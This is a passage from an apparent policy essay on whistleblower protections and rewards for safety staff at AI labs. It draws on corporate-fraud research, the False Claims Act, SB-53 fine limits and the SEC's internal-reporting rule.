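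Other federal legislation could weaken California's existing whistleblower protections. Reuters reported that Senate negotiators were discussing a measure in September that would stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks. Wiblin criticised Anthropic for privately promoting a draft bill that would have overridden most of the leading state AI laws. After public criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite that part. If Congress replaces state laws without including its own whistleblower protections, safety staff in California might lose some of theirs.

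### Who exposes corporate fraud

Evidence from other industries suggests that employees play a large part in exposing wrongdoing, but that legal protection may not be enough to make them speak up. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, 2010) examines who exposed 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17%, journalists 13%, auditors 10%, and the US financial markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, 7%.

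Among employees who accused large companies of fraud and whose names became public, 82% said that the company had fired them, pushed them to quit or significantly changed their duties. That is far above the 30% risk at which Heron's evaluator stays silent. Someone who questions a test plan in a meeting probably faces a much smaller risk than someone who accuses a large company of fraud.

Financial rewards seem to make employees more likely to report fraud. Under the False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the US government can receive a share of the money it recovers. These rewards are most often available in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care and only 14% in other industries, with no sign that the rewards led to more frivolous lawsuits. Health companies differ from others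 in many ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap, and the study could include only frauds that someone eventually discovered. The researchers also doubted that job protection alone would persuade many people to report fraud, since it only lets a whistleblower keep her current job, working with colleagues she has accused.

A reward adds to the left-hand side of the reporting condition. When r is 0.3, Heron's evaluator needs an extra 0.4 to break even by speaking up, and a 10% chance of a reward worth 4 would provide it. Grassley's bill offers no reward. Fraud also produces money that the government can recover and share, but a danger reported in time may never cause a loss, so there may be no money to share.

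Rewarding staff who report AI safety violations with a percentage of the fine would often be too little to offset the risk of losing their jobs. SB-53's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, so a 30% reward would be at most $300,000. An evaluator with $2.5 million in unvested stock and a 30% risk of being dismissed for reporting would have an expected loss of $750,000. A useful reward would have to come from a separate fund or from much larger fines.

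Rewards could also encourage staff to go straight to a regulator when their manager might have fixed the problem that day. The SEC's whistleblower programme has a rule to limit this. If an employee reports inside the company first and goes to the SEC within 120 days, the SEC treats her as having reported to it on the date of her internal report, so she can give her employer a chance to act without losing her place to someone who reports after that date. A reward programme for AI labs could copy the rule with a shorter deadline, because a lab can release a model and start training its successor within 120 days.
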